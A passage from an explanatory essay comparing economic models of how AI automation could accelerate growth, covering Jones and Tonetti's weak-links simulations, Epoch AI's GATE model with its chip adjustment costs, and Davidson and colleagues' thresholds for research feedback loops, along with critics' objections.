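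A second simulation asks what would happen if machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Machines then improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, and the strength of the loop is about 2. The authors have revised both simulations during 2026:

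| Version | Output above trend in 2040, past pattern | Output above trend in 2060, past pattern | Growth in 2040, Moore's Law Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | not included |
| March | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May (slides) | 4% | 15% | 13% |

The revisions make little difference to the first simulation. An economy 15% above trend in 2060 has gained about seven years of ordinary growth over four decades. By contrast, output in the fast case in the May slides is 3.2 times its trend by 2040 and 23.5 times by 2050. These dates are too early because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, more than twice the usual US rate. If it started in 2026 instead, growth would reach 13% after the same twenty years, in the mid-2040s.

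Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The long-run results differ greatly. Growth explodes if machines do everything, but it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, if people keep 3% of tasks. When automation follows its past pattern, however, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. Whether AI can ever do the last few tasks therefore barely affects growth in the next few decades, unless automation becomes much faster than it has been.

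Neither simulation includes a shortage of chips or power. The model treats all machines as one kind of capital, which the economy acquires by investing a fifth of its output. It also has no delay in adoption, since companies switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper. Past technologies spread more slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* Factories had to change their layout before electric motors were much use. A similar delay with AI would make growth slower than in the simulations.

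### Whether AI will repeat the history of computers

The small effect of 100 million times more transistors is good evidence about cheaper calculation but poor evidence about machines that can do most cognitive work. Past computers became vastly better at a limited set of tasks, and Jones and Tonetti's calculation for 1950 shows how little growth comes from improving machines at a fixed set of tasks. AI can also take over new tasks, including some of the judgement about which matrix to invert.

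The main disagreement is over how fast automation will spread. In Jones and Tonetti's data, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. That share would halve in about 41 years at the past rate of 1.7% a year, or in about 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2%. For it to fall to 1% within a decade, firms would have to automate a quarter of the remaining tasks every year.

McCluskey predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. He attributes the difference almost entirely to when robots will be able to do general work as well as people, which he expects around 2030. He argues that once machines can do the remaining human tasks, the elasticity between those tasks hardly matters. He also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

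His evidence is strongest for cognitive work. He cites measurements by the research group METR of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. His claim that the same pattern will hold for physical work has much less support, mainly early demonstrations of robots with better dexterity. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. Most of these tasks need a body as well as intelligence. Even if a suitable robot existed in 2030, industry would still have to build a great many.

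In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the economist Dominic Coey (2026) raises a different objection, that every new idea in the model improves all machines by the same proportion. Companies therefore can't aim their research at the tasks that hold output back, although those tasks would be the most profitable to automate. This omission is real but matters less than it seems, because companies had the same incentive throughout the period used to fit the model, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. It would matter more only if the incentive became much stronger or if AI made research easier to direct. Coey thinks AI may make research easier to direct by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. In that case, the model's assumptions about research, which are based on the past, would be too pessimistic.

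Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that grows with investment in AI. The model's machines can already replace people completely at any task they perform, but they are very bad at the tasks people still do, and they improve at those tasks only as ideas accumulate. If digital workers were good at those tasks from the start, investment could supply the labour that the simulations treat as scarce. The model also assumes that either a machine or a worker does each task alone, but Coey suggests that people may do some of the remaining tasks jointly with AI. Better machines would then make people more productive at the tasks that hold output back, and growth could be faster than in the simulations. Finally, he notes that the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot show AI speeding up its own development. Davidson and colleagues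 do model that process, and find conditions under which automation is fast enough to overcome the weak links.

Jones accepts much of this. In a talk in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he says he leans towards the view that AI will accelerate growth, although he has spent his career studying the steady 2% trend. One reason is that in late 2024, OpenAI's o1 model took five minutes to correctly solve a problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. He also sees no obvious point at which the optimistic story must fail. In that story, AI first automates programming, then helps to design better AI, then does most work that people do on computers, and finally helps to design capable robots.

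In a podcast interview, Jones says he considers much faster growth possible within 25 years (McDowell 2026). In his and Tonetti's simulation of the past pattern, the acceleration is hard to notice for 75 years, but they regard their simulations as extremes and expect the future to mix them. Jones also takes seriously the more modest possibility that AI will only keep growth at 2% for another fifty years. Electricity, engines and computers may each have done the same when growth would otherwise have slowed, because ideas within any one technology become harder to find.

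The weak links in his model are always people, but he told the interviewer that land and natural resources could be weak links too. McCluskey expects such limits, especially energy, to matter more than human labour after 2030.

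## The view that investment will overcome the limits: the GATE model

Jones and Tonetti's simulations fix investment at a fifth of output, however much automation might earn. In the GATE model, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, investment depends on those potential earnings. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI were expected to take over most of their work, it could be worth spending trillions on chips, even at inflated prices, to bring automation forward by a few years. On this view, shortages make the transition expensive but don't prevent it.

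GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. In economics, an endogenous quantity is one that a model calculates instead of taking as given. GATE calculates investment, the stock of chips, the pace of research and the share of tasks that AI can do. These quantities form a loop. Investment buys compute, which is used to train more capable models and run more digital workers. The digital workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

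### Davidson's earlier framework

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) had already set out most of this loop. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from handing over the work and could do so within a year. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

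Davidson estimated the time between the two AIs from the extra effective compute needed to train the second and the rate at which effective compute in the largest training run grows. His best guess was that the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, but he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Effective compute in the largest run grows through better software, cheaper chips and higher spending. With human effort alone, he expected it to grow about fivefold a year at first, slowing to about 2.5-fold once that run used so many of the world's AI chips that its share could rise no further. The average is roughly 3.2-fold a year, which multiplies effective compute by 10,000 in eight years.

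A fuller model of human investment lengthened this to 12 years. When Davidson let AI speed up research and raise output, the time fell to five years. He then ran the model many times with randomly drawn assumptions. The median was three years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The short times come mostly from cases in which full automation needs relatively little compute, because the remaining increase is then small and the largest training run can still grow by using a larger share of the world's chips. Because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use, among other things, Davidson kept three years as his personal median but gave a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

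Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model, as it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson had to assume how fast people would raise their spending, whereas GATE calculates how much spending would pay off. GATE also has a formula for the extra cost of building up compute quickly.

### The price of adding chips quickly

The formula, which Epoch AI sets out in its documentation, compares the cost of new compute with a frictionless price, the price if suppliers faced no bottlenecks. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Then

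actual cost ÷ frictionless cost = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x).

The number a, in years, reflects how long the industry normally takes to expand, and χ sets how steeply costs rise beyond that pace. For very small additions the ratio is 1. With a = 1 and χ = 3, doubling the stock in a year gives (2³ − 1) ÷ 3, or 2.3 times the frictionless price. GATE's default values are harsher:

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | a = 1, χ = 3 | Default: a = 2, χ = 4 |
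|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 300% | 7 | 100 |

These are average costs. In the default case, a buyer who doubles the stock pays 27 times the frictionless price for the last chip. The value of a comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. The value of χ is a judgement that chip supply is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses a = 1 and χ = 2. With those milder values, an economy that spent the equivalent of its whole capital stock on new capital in one year would lose 27% of the money to adjustment costs. (The documentation puts the loss at around 70%, but in the formula 73% of the money is still productive.)

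Extra money therefore buys less and less compute. GATE starts with a stock of 10^28 operations a year and a frictionless price of one dollar for 10^18 operations a year. Spending $200 billion in the first year, roughly what the biggest AI companies spent in 2024, would add about 1.3 times the starting stock. Spending $20 trillion, a hundred times as much, would add about 5.1 times the starting stock, which is only about four times as much new compute. The model's investors may still find that worthwhile.

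Chips also wear out. Each year the stock changes by

new compute − 0.3 × existing stock.

The 30% annual depreciation rate comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose 18,688 processors ran for an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, the stock of chips would halve in about 2.3 years without new purchases. The adjustment cost applies to replacements as well as additions, so an industry that only replaced its worn-out chips would pay 2.3 times the frictionless price every year. That is hard to justify, because a supplier that sells the same quantity every year has no expansion to pay for.

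### Ceilings on efficiency and heat

Research makes new chips cheaper per operation and makes software more efficient. For hardware, GATE uses

yearly growth in efficiency = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × Λ,

where H is operations a year per dollar, R is research spending and θ is a constant that matches the growth to recent experience. The equation for software has the same form. At the start, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5% a year and software efficiency by 70%, both compounding continuously, so software efficiency doubles in about a year. Because λ is only 0.14, doubling research spending speeds progress up by just 10%. The term with φ makes progress harder as efficiency rises. If spending stays the same, a tenfold gain slows hardware research by 16% and software research by about half.

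The last factor, Λ, brings progress to a halt at a ceiling. It equals

(log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H_start),

which is the part of the distance that remains, counted in factors of ten. By default hardware can become 100,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and software 10,000 times. After a hundredfold software gain, half the distance remains and Λ cuts the growth rate in half. The hardware ceiling rests on estimates of how little energy today's type of transistor could use. The software ceiling is close to a guess, and users of the model can set it anywhere from 50 to 100 million.

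A separate limit applies to all computing together, because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. With Q for the stock of compute and C for the limit,

usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q/C), where C = 2 × 10^38 operations a year.

A stock equal to 1% of C loses about 1% of its usefulness, and a stock equal to C loses half. Epoch AI calculated C by multiplying the highest energy efficiency today's type of transistor could reach, about 4 × 10^15 operations per joule, by 1% of the energy the Earth gives off each year. That 1% is about a hundred times the energy humanity now uses in a year.

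The world's chips in January 2026, running all year, could perform about 5 × 10^29 operations. The heat limit is about 400 million times higher, and even if the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about 17 years to reach it. If chips never became more efficient than the H100, which performs roughly 10^12 operations per joule, the same amount of heat would allow only 5 × 10^34 operations, and the stock would reach that in about ten years at that growth rate. In either case, the heat limit won't matter in the next few years.

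### From computing power to automated tasks

GATE ranks all the work in the economy from the easiest task for AI to the hardest and assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task. The share that AI can do depends on the effective compute that has gone into training. It begins at 10%, stays there until training passes about 10^30.5 operations, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. In between, every tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points:

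| Effective training compute (operations) | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^30.5 | 10% |
| 10^32.5 | 40% |
| 10^34.5 | 70% |
| 10^36.5 | 100% |

The figure of 10^36.5 comes from Cotra's comparisons of AI with the brain and with evolution, and the model allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. An effective training run 200 times as large would be enough to start automating new tasks, because more computation during inference can make up for about a 300-fold shortfall in training. The first digital workers on those tasks would need about 100,000 times the usual inference computation.

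The compute per digital worker also rises with difficulty, from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks, such as reading printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest. The upper figure is about 3 × 10^16 operations a second, which would take about 30 H100s running 2025 software. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, such a worker would cost about $80 an hour. If software kept improving at its starting pace, the cost would fall below $25 an hour within two years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16% chance of getting below $25 an hour by 2043. Much of GATE's optimism therefore comes from its assumption about running costs.

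### From automated tasks to output

Digital workers and people can both do the automated tasks, while only people can do the rest. GATE combines all tasks into a single labour input using the elasticity formula from earlier, with a default elasticity of 0.6. Output is then

TFP × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35,

with TFP constant. Users can add land and other natural resources, but by default these place no limit on output.

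The formula shows why weak links slow this economy less than they slow Jones and Tonetti's. Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 40%, and digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks no longer limit the labour input. People's share of tasks falls from 90% to 60%, so if they can change jobs freely, each remaining task gets 1.5 times as many people. The labour input then grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity. If nobody can change jobs, the factor is 1.5^(σ/(1−σ)).

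| Elasticity between tasks | Growth in labour input if workers move freely | If no worker can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (GATE's default) | 2.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 0.17 (the lowest GATE allows) | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold |

Lowering the elasticity reduces the gain considerably, but it stays large as long as displaced workers find other work. Growth then depends on how fast the share of automated tasks rises. A 2.8-fold increase in the labour input means growth of about 23% a year over five years or 11% a year over ten. Jones and Tonetti measured machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, raising the automated share from 10% to 40% would take 24 years, and the labour input would grow by about 4% a year. The two groups count automated tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests they disagree more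 about the speed of automation than about the strength of weak links.

### Simulated growth and investment

In the simulations released with *GATE*, investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model was released. Most of this spending came before AI produced much of value. Even with modest returns to research, the economy had enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and growth during the transition was 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year.

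Three months later, Epoch AI published more detailed results in Potlogea and Ho (2025). *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that with the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, while explosive growth requires AI to do 50–70%. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that growth rose so much so long before full automation. Tightening the weak links typically did not prevent a large acceleration within the first five simulated years.

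The default run also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call far too aggressive to be plausible. To temper such results, users can switch on three add-ons:

- Companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, because rivals copy it, so they invest less in it.
- Investors don't know how far automation will go. In Potlogea and Ho's test they see a 50% chance that it stops at 30% of tasks, and they find out only when AI gets there.
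- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three included, growth in the model is 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho give separate results only for investment. In the default run, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The first add-on counts each research dollar as ten cents, but this hardly changes the result. One likely reason is that a tenfold cut in research spending lowers the model's expected pace of progress by only about 28%. The add-on also does not discount spending on chips. Adding investors' uncertainty lowers AI investment to about 15% of output. The table above indicates the scale of the third add-on's effect. At GATE's default elasticity, immobile workers reduce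 the growth in labour input from 2.8-fold to 1.9-fold.

Epoch AI describes these runs as conditional on the assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern and warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan.

### Whether one planner is a fair stand-in for investors

The $25 trillion figure comes from a model in which a single planner controls the world economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, chips, two kinds of research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training and inference. The planner aims to make a typical household as well off as possible over many decades, giving less weight to later consumption. The planner knows exactly how automation will unfold unless the model's uncertainty add-on is turned on.

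Real investors spent nothing close to $25 trillion in 2025. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may expect regulation or high taxes on AI profits, may be unsure about the cost of robots, or may just be cautious. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see, but they still consider the gap some evidence that the world invests too little. That inference is weak, because a model so wrong about spending in its first year is probably wrong about the reward for spending too. Underinvestment also harms the simulated economy less than the size of the spending gap suggests, because under the default formula an economy that spends a hundredth as much still adds a quarter as many chips.

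Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, economists who discuss AI research in a podcast, object to the planner on other grounds in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Both put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell argues that the planner mainly serves to set the saving rate, and does it badly. Full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do, and governments can also change saving through their deficits. He would let the model's users choose the saving rate.

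Benzell also points out that GATE's planner never trains the same model twice, whereas competing laboratories duplicate much of each other's work. He would divide the training compute by five to account for this. Under GATE's automation rule, that lowers the share of automated tasks by about 10 percentage points. This matters, but while compute is growing this fast, it would probably delay the results by only about a year.

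The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published with the model, considers a planner a reasonable starting point. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies, which could change the timing a lot. He also doubts that companies do less AI research than would be best for society, since they don't bear the harm it may cause.

### Whether money can buy time

GATE has no equation for power plants or grid connections. Its only limit on energy is the heat limit, which matters once computing uses many times the energy that humanity uses today. Its starting price for compute covers an H100 but not the building, cooling and power supply around it. The GATE paper lists electricity and advanced chip factories among the constraints that the adjustment cost may not fully capture. Users can raise the adjustment-cost parameters a and χ to stand in for these constraints. At the highest permitted values,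 doubling the stock in a year costs 156 times what it would without adjustment costs.

This substitute represents a delay as a higher price, so GATE directly contradicts Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who think money can do little to speed up factory construction. Under the formula, a planner who decides in January to add three times the existing stock of chips can get them within the year by paying 100 times the frictionless price. The formula is more reasonable over five or ten years, because investors can order factories and power stations in advance and pay extra to build many at once. But in the default run, growth surges within the first few years, when construction time matters most.

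For slower expansions, the formula may instead overstate the price. With the default settings, buyers expanding 3.3-fold a year, the pace since 2022, would have paid at least 20 times the frictionless price, yet the price per operation fell. The default cost curve therefore looks too steep for those years, although chipmakers could divert capacity from other products more easily then than now.

### Tasks, robots and rules

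Benzell and Fradkin think that the GATE model covers compute in too much detail and the step from compute to automated work in too little. No data support the shape of the rule the model uses for that step. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the surge moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings he could and still got 10% growth in 2030. He argues that the model should at least allow for an outcome in which growth does not take off.

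They also object to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, which assumes that trimming hedges and driving buses can substitute for each other as easily as any other two tasks. Benzell expects the few tasks with no close substitute to hold the economy back, so he would set the elasticity low. Golub mainly objects that the elasticity never changes. An AI that helps experienced staff today might later supervise or replace them, and he thinks allowing for this could change the model's predictions considerably.

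In GATE, digital workers can do physical work without robots, so a planner with enough compute could automate mining or nursing. Epoch AI names this as one cause of the model's unrealistic results. Benzell argues that full automation would mean replacing most of today's machinery with a different kind, which could be slow. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* points out that GATE also omits regulation, law and social resistance, and raises the concern that without them the model cannot show what to expect if AI does not take off rapidly.

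### Sources of growth that GATE leaves out

Other omissions make the model too cautious. GATE holds total factor productivity constant, so AI never invents a medicine or improves a factory, and growth comes only from adding workers and machines. Benzell notes that AI may be most useful where machines already do the work, for instance by running a warehouse's heating more efficiently, and GATE leaves these gains out. They would add little in the first few years but could matter a lot after a decade or two.

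Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, thinks that GATE's assumptions in effect rule out AI that works much better or faster than people. Once AI can do every task, the model's planner stops training new AI models, because better ones would have no use. Greenblatt found that even GATE's scenario for the fastest 5% of cases was much slower than the outcome he considers most likely. But he thinks GATE represents better than earlier models how AI could earn money that pays for more chip factories.

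Potlogea and Ho say that criticism from both sides is a reason for moderate confidence, and that it is a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. That range excludes few serious forecasts, and the simulations do not narrow it much. The simulations do give good reason to think that weak links alone would not keep growth near 3% if AI took over tasks quickly. They are poor evidence about when that might happen, because the early surge depends on $25 trillion of investment, factories that are ready within a year and robots that do not have to be built.

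Greenblatt could not tell from the paper whether AI in GATE can speed up the building of chip factories. In the equations, AI can do so only by raising output, which leaves more money to spend. The numbers a and χ stay the same however capable AI becomes, so even an AI that could do every engineer's job would not shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

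## The view that AI research and chip-making will speed each other up

In GATE, money buys research on chips and software, so AI speeds up that research only by making the world richer. Davidson and colleagues, in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, let AI do part of the research itself. They calculate how much of the work AI must take over for growth to keep accelerating. With their preferred numbers, 13% of tasks is enough. This figure is not directly comparable with the 50–70% at which growth becomes explosive in GATE, because growth just past the 13% threshold may rise slowly and be far below 30% a year.

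### How AI feeds back into research

The model has ordinary production and three research sectors. Software research reduces the computation that a digital worker needs. Hardware research increases the number of operations that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. General research covers everything else, such as seeds and medicines, and raises total factor productivity (TFP). In all three sectors, progress gets harder as the easier ideas run out. When only people do research, technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and population growth eventually limits how fast that number can grow.

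Two kinds of feedback can make digital workers multiply much faster than people. In technological feedback, digital workers improve software and chips, so the same spending supports more digital workers, who do more research. Economic feedback is the loop already in GATE, in which higher output pays for chips that run more digital workers. General research strengthens economic feedback because better technology across the economy raises the output that pays for chips.

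### The condition for accelerating growth

Growth accelerates in the model if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1.

The symbols mean:

- f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of tasks that AI does in production, software research, hardware research and general research.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in each research sector. If research effort rises by 1%, technology eventually rises by 1/β %.
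- α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is the labour share, about 0.6.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose the number of digital workers rises by 1%. Production rises by f_Y %, and if the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, it buys f_Y % more of them. Effort in software research rises by f_S %, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S % more efficient, so the same chips can run f_S/β_S % more digital workers. Hardware research works in the same way. General research raises productivity by f_A/β_A %. Dividing this by the labour share gives the rise in output, which is larger because a more productive economy also accumulates more machines. Adding the four effects gives the further increase in digital workers that follows from the first 1%.

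Davidson and his co-authors set β_S at about 1, β_H at 0.2 and β_A at 3.1. Doubling research effort therefore eventually doubles software efficiency, makes hardware 32 times as efficient (five doublings) and raises general productivity by 25%. The four shares in the condition then have weights of 1, 1, 5 and 0.54:

| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum if AI does a share f of them | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
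| Everywhere equally | 7.5 × f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% just reaches the threshold |
| Production only | 1 × f | 100% just reaches the threshold |
| General research only | 0.54 × f | Cannot reach it |

If AI does 10% of tasks everywhere, the sum is about 0.75. An extra 1% of digital workers then leads to another 0.75%, then 0.57%, and the additions shrink toward zero. At 15% the sum is 1.13, and each addition is larger than the last. Growth also rises well before the sum reaches 1. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about the paper, reports that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the steady growth rate.

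Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build on the same framework in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate, very roughly, that the loops are getting stronger but are still below the threshold for sustained acceleration, even though AI already does a good deal of software research.

### Why chip research counts for so much

A task in hardware research counts five times as much in the condition as one in production or software research, and about nine times as much as one in general research. (The column's figure is about ten times as much as one in production, which fits the comparison with general research better.) The weight comes from the history of Moore's Law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The return to research still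 looks very high, because transistor numbers grew by about 35% a year over the period while research effort grew by about 7%, so each doubling of effort came with five doublings of transistors.

The low threshold depends mainly on this return of 5. In *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”* (2025), which covers an earlier draft, Paul Luk of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked how stable this return would be in future. Luk calculated that with a return of 2, the economy would need to automate about 22% of tasks. GATE's default values imply a long-run return just under 2, though GATE measures research by spending rather than by the number of researchers.

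Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also start from a return of 5, but adjust it several times in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough note from the research group Forethought. If human thinking makes up 60% of what goes into hardware research and the rest is equipment and materials, automating only the thinking gives a return of 3. They double this to 6 because more computing power also lets companies train more capable AI, a benefit the condition above leaves out. They then lower it to about 4 because the easier ideas are running out, and somewhat further because many experts think today's chip technology is near its limits.

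| Doublings of hardware efficiency per doubling of research | Everywhere equally | Software and hardware research | Hardware research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 22% | 33% | 50% |

Even with a return of 2, the thresholds are well short of full automation. But automating half of all hardware research is much harder than automating a fifth, because much of this research involves physical experiments and knowledge that engineers pass on in person.

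### A singularity within six years

In one simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. Within six years the economy reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. So little automation outside software is enough because full automation of software research contributes 1 to the sum in the condition, which already puts the economy at the threshold. The 5% elsewhere adds 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 0.33, and three quarters of that comes from hardware research.

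The result is therefore sensitive to β_S. If software ideas became harder to find twice as quickly (β_S = 2), the sum would be 0.83 and growth would not keep accelerating. The simulation also leaves out weak links.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models takes the infinity literally. In the simplest curve that ends in a singularity, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left. An economy growing at 3% a year with six years to go would reach 30% growth only about seven months before the end, when output would be about 50% above its starting level. The rest of the rise would happen in those last months, and everything the economy uses would have to multiply within weeks. If its assumptions hold, the simulation is better evidence that growth could rise a lot within several years than that anything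 in particular would happen in year six.

An economy only slightly past the threshold would take much longer. Suppose technology takes two years to double and each later doubling takes 2% less time than the one before. The singularity is then 100 years away. It is 20 years away if each doubling takes 10% less time, and four years away if each takes half as long. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge in their column that output may take many decades to diverge when the feedback is only just strong enough.

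### The race between automation and scarcity

All these thresholds depend on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. AI's share of the value of the work then equals its share of tasks and does not change as digital workers multiply. With a lower elasticity, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, more digital workers lower AI's share of the value, so each further increase in their number adds less to research. Automating new tasks raises the share again. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still accelerate if new automation outpaces the decline in AI's share.

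The formula for combining tasks shows how fast automation might have to be. With an elasticity of 0.5, and people moving freely to the remaining tasks,

AI's share of value ÷ people's share = (automated tasks ÷ other tasks)² × (people ÷ digital workers).

If there are 1,000 human chip researchers and 250 digital ones, and AI does 20% of the tasks, AI's share of the value is also 20%, enough to reach the threshold for hardware research alone. If the number of digital researchers rises a hundredfold to 25,000 and AI still does only 20% of the tasks, its share of the value falls to 0.25%. AI would have to do 71% of the tasks to keep its share at 20%, or only 39% with an elasticity of 0.8.

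If the digital workforce grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity has since 2022, it would grow a hundredfold in just under four years. To reach 71% in that time, AI would have to take over about 23% of the remaining tasks each year. At the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti measured for American business, the change would take about 60 years. Research done mostly on computers could well automate much faster than the average business. But even with a low threshold, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks for the acceleration to last, unless tasks substitute for each other very easily.

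### Better designs and slow factories

The condition contains no factories, tools or grid connections, so a discovery in hardware research becomes cheaper computing straight away.

Better chip designs can increase computing power even when factories expand slowly. If TSMC can produce only a fixed number of wafers, a design that performs twice as many operations per wafer doubles the computing power of its output without a new factory. Similarly, a data centre that cannot get a larger grid connection can replace its chips with ones that do more work per watt. Shortages of wafers and power therefore make research into chip design more valuable. Such research helps less if memory is the scarce component, unless the new design also needs less memory for the same work.

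However, the return of 5 comes from several decades in which better chips depended on new manufacturing technology as well as new designs. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) says that factories can begin making a new design within weeks. An improvement to ASML's EUV machines takes longer, because ASML must build the new machines and chipmakers must install them. Ord expects a successor to EUV to take decades. The history of Moore's Law is therefore a poor guide to how much AI could gain from redesigning chips for existing factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current type of chip, which is less than seven doublings.

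AI may speed up chip design a lot. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Zihao Wang (2026), an independent researcher, cites suppliers' reports of AI tools that cut one checking process from five weeks to under a day and produced a checked circuit description up to 50 times faster. These are sellers' figures for selected tasks. Wang compares them with the time that wafers spend in the factory, which was about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, according to industry figures from 2021. In an example with made-up proportions, he assumes that design, checking and physical layout take 70% of a chip project's time, manufacturing takes 20% and testing the finished chip takes 10%. Even if AI reduced the first 70% to nothing, the project would be only about 3.3 times as fast.

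AI might save more time by preventing mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects succeeded on the first manufacturing attempt. Each new attempt requires another pass through the factory, so more thorough checking could speed up delivery even if it lengthened the design stage.

Manufacturing time also rules out a literal singularity. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed makes them twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, this produces the four-year singularity described above. But the fifth doubling would take less than seven weeks, under half the time that an advanced wafer now spends in the factory. Ord proves that when progress comes in separate rounds, it cannot reach a singularity unless the length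 of a round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If rounds could never be shorter than 14 weeks and each one doubled computing power, growth would level off at about 13-fold a year, which is still extremely fast. Even 14 weeks is an optimistic minimum, since Forethought's researchers estimated in 2025 that factories would take about a year to make as many AI chips as already existed.

A fixed delay slows acceleration but doesn't necessarily stop it, because the gain in each round could still keep growing. The threshold also doesn't depend much on whether extra money can quickly buy more chips. If factories were so slow that higher economic output led to no additional chips, the economic feedback would disappear, but AI could still cross the threshold by doing 17% of software and hardware research. Slow manufacturing mainly casts doubt on how soon better hardware would arrive, and therefore on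 the simulation's figure of six years.

In another respect, the model may be too cautious. Ord points out that models of this kind treat software progress as a fall in the computation that AI needs, which produces more AI workers of the same ability. AI that also became better at research could find improvements that a larger group of ordinary researchers would miss.

### Better chips and more chips

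Davidson and his NBER co-authors treat hardware research as one sector and count factory construction as part of general investment. Forethought's researchers distinguish three feedback loops that could each speed up AI. In the software loop, AI improves AI programs. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by doing all the physical work, from mining the materials to building and running the factories.

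| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to refit factories and many months to make the chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
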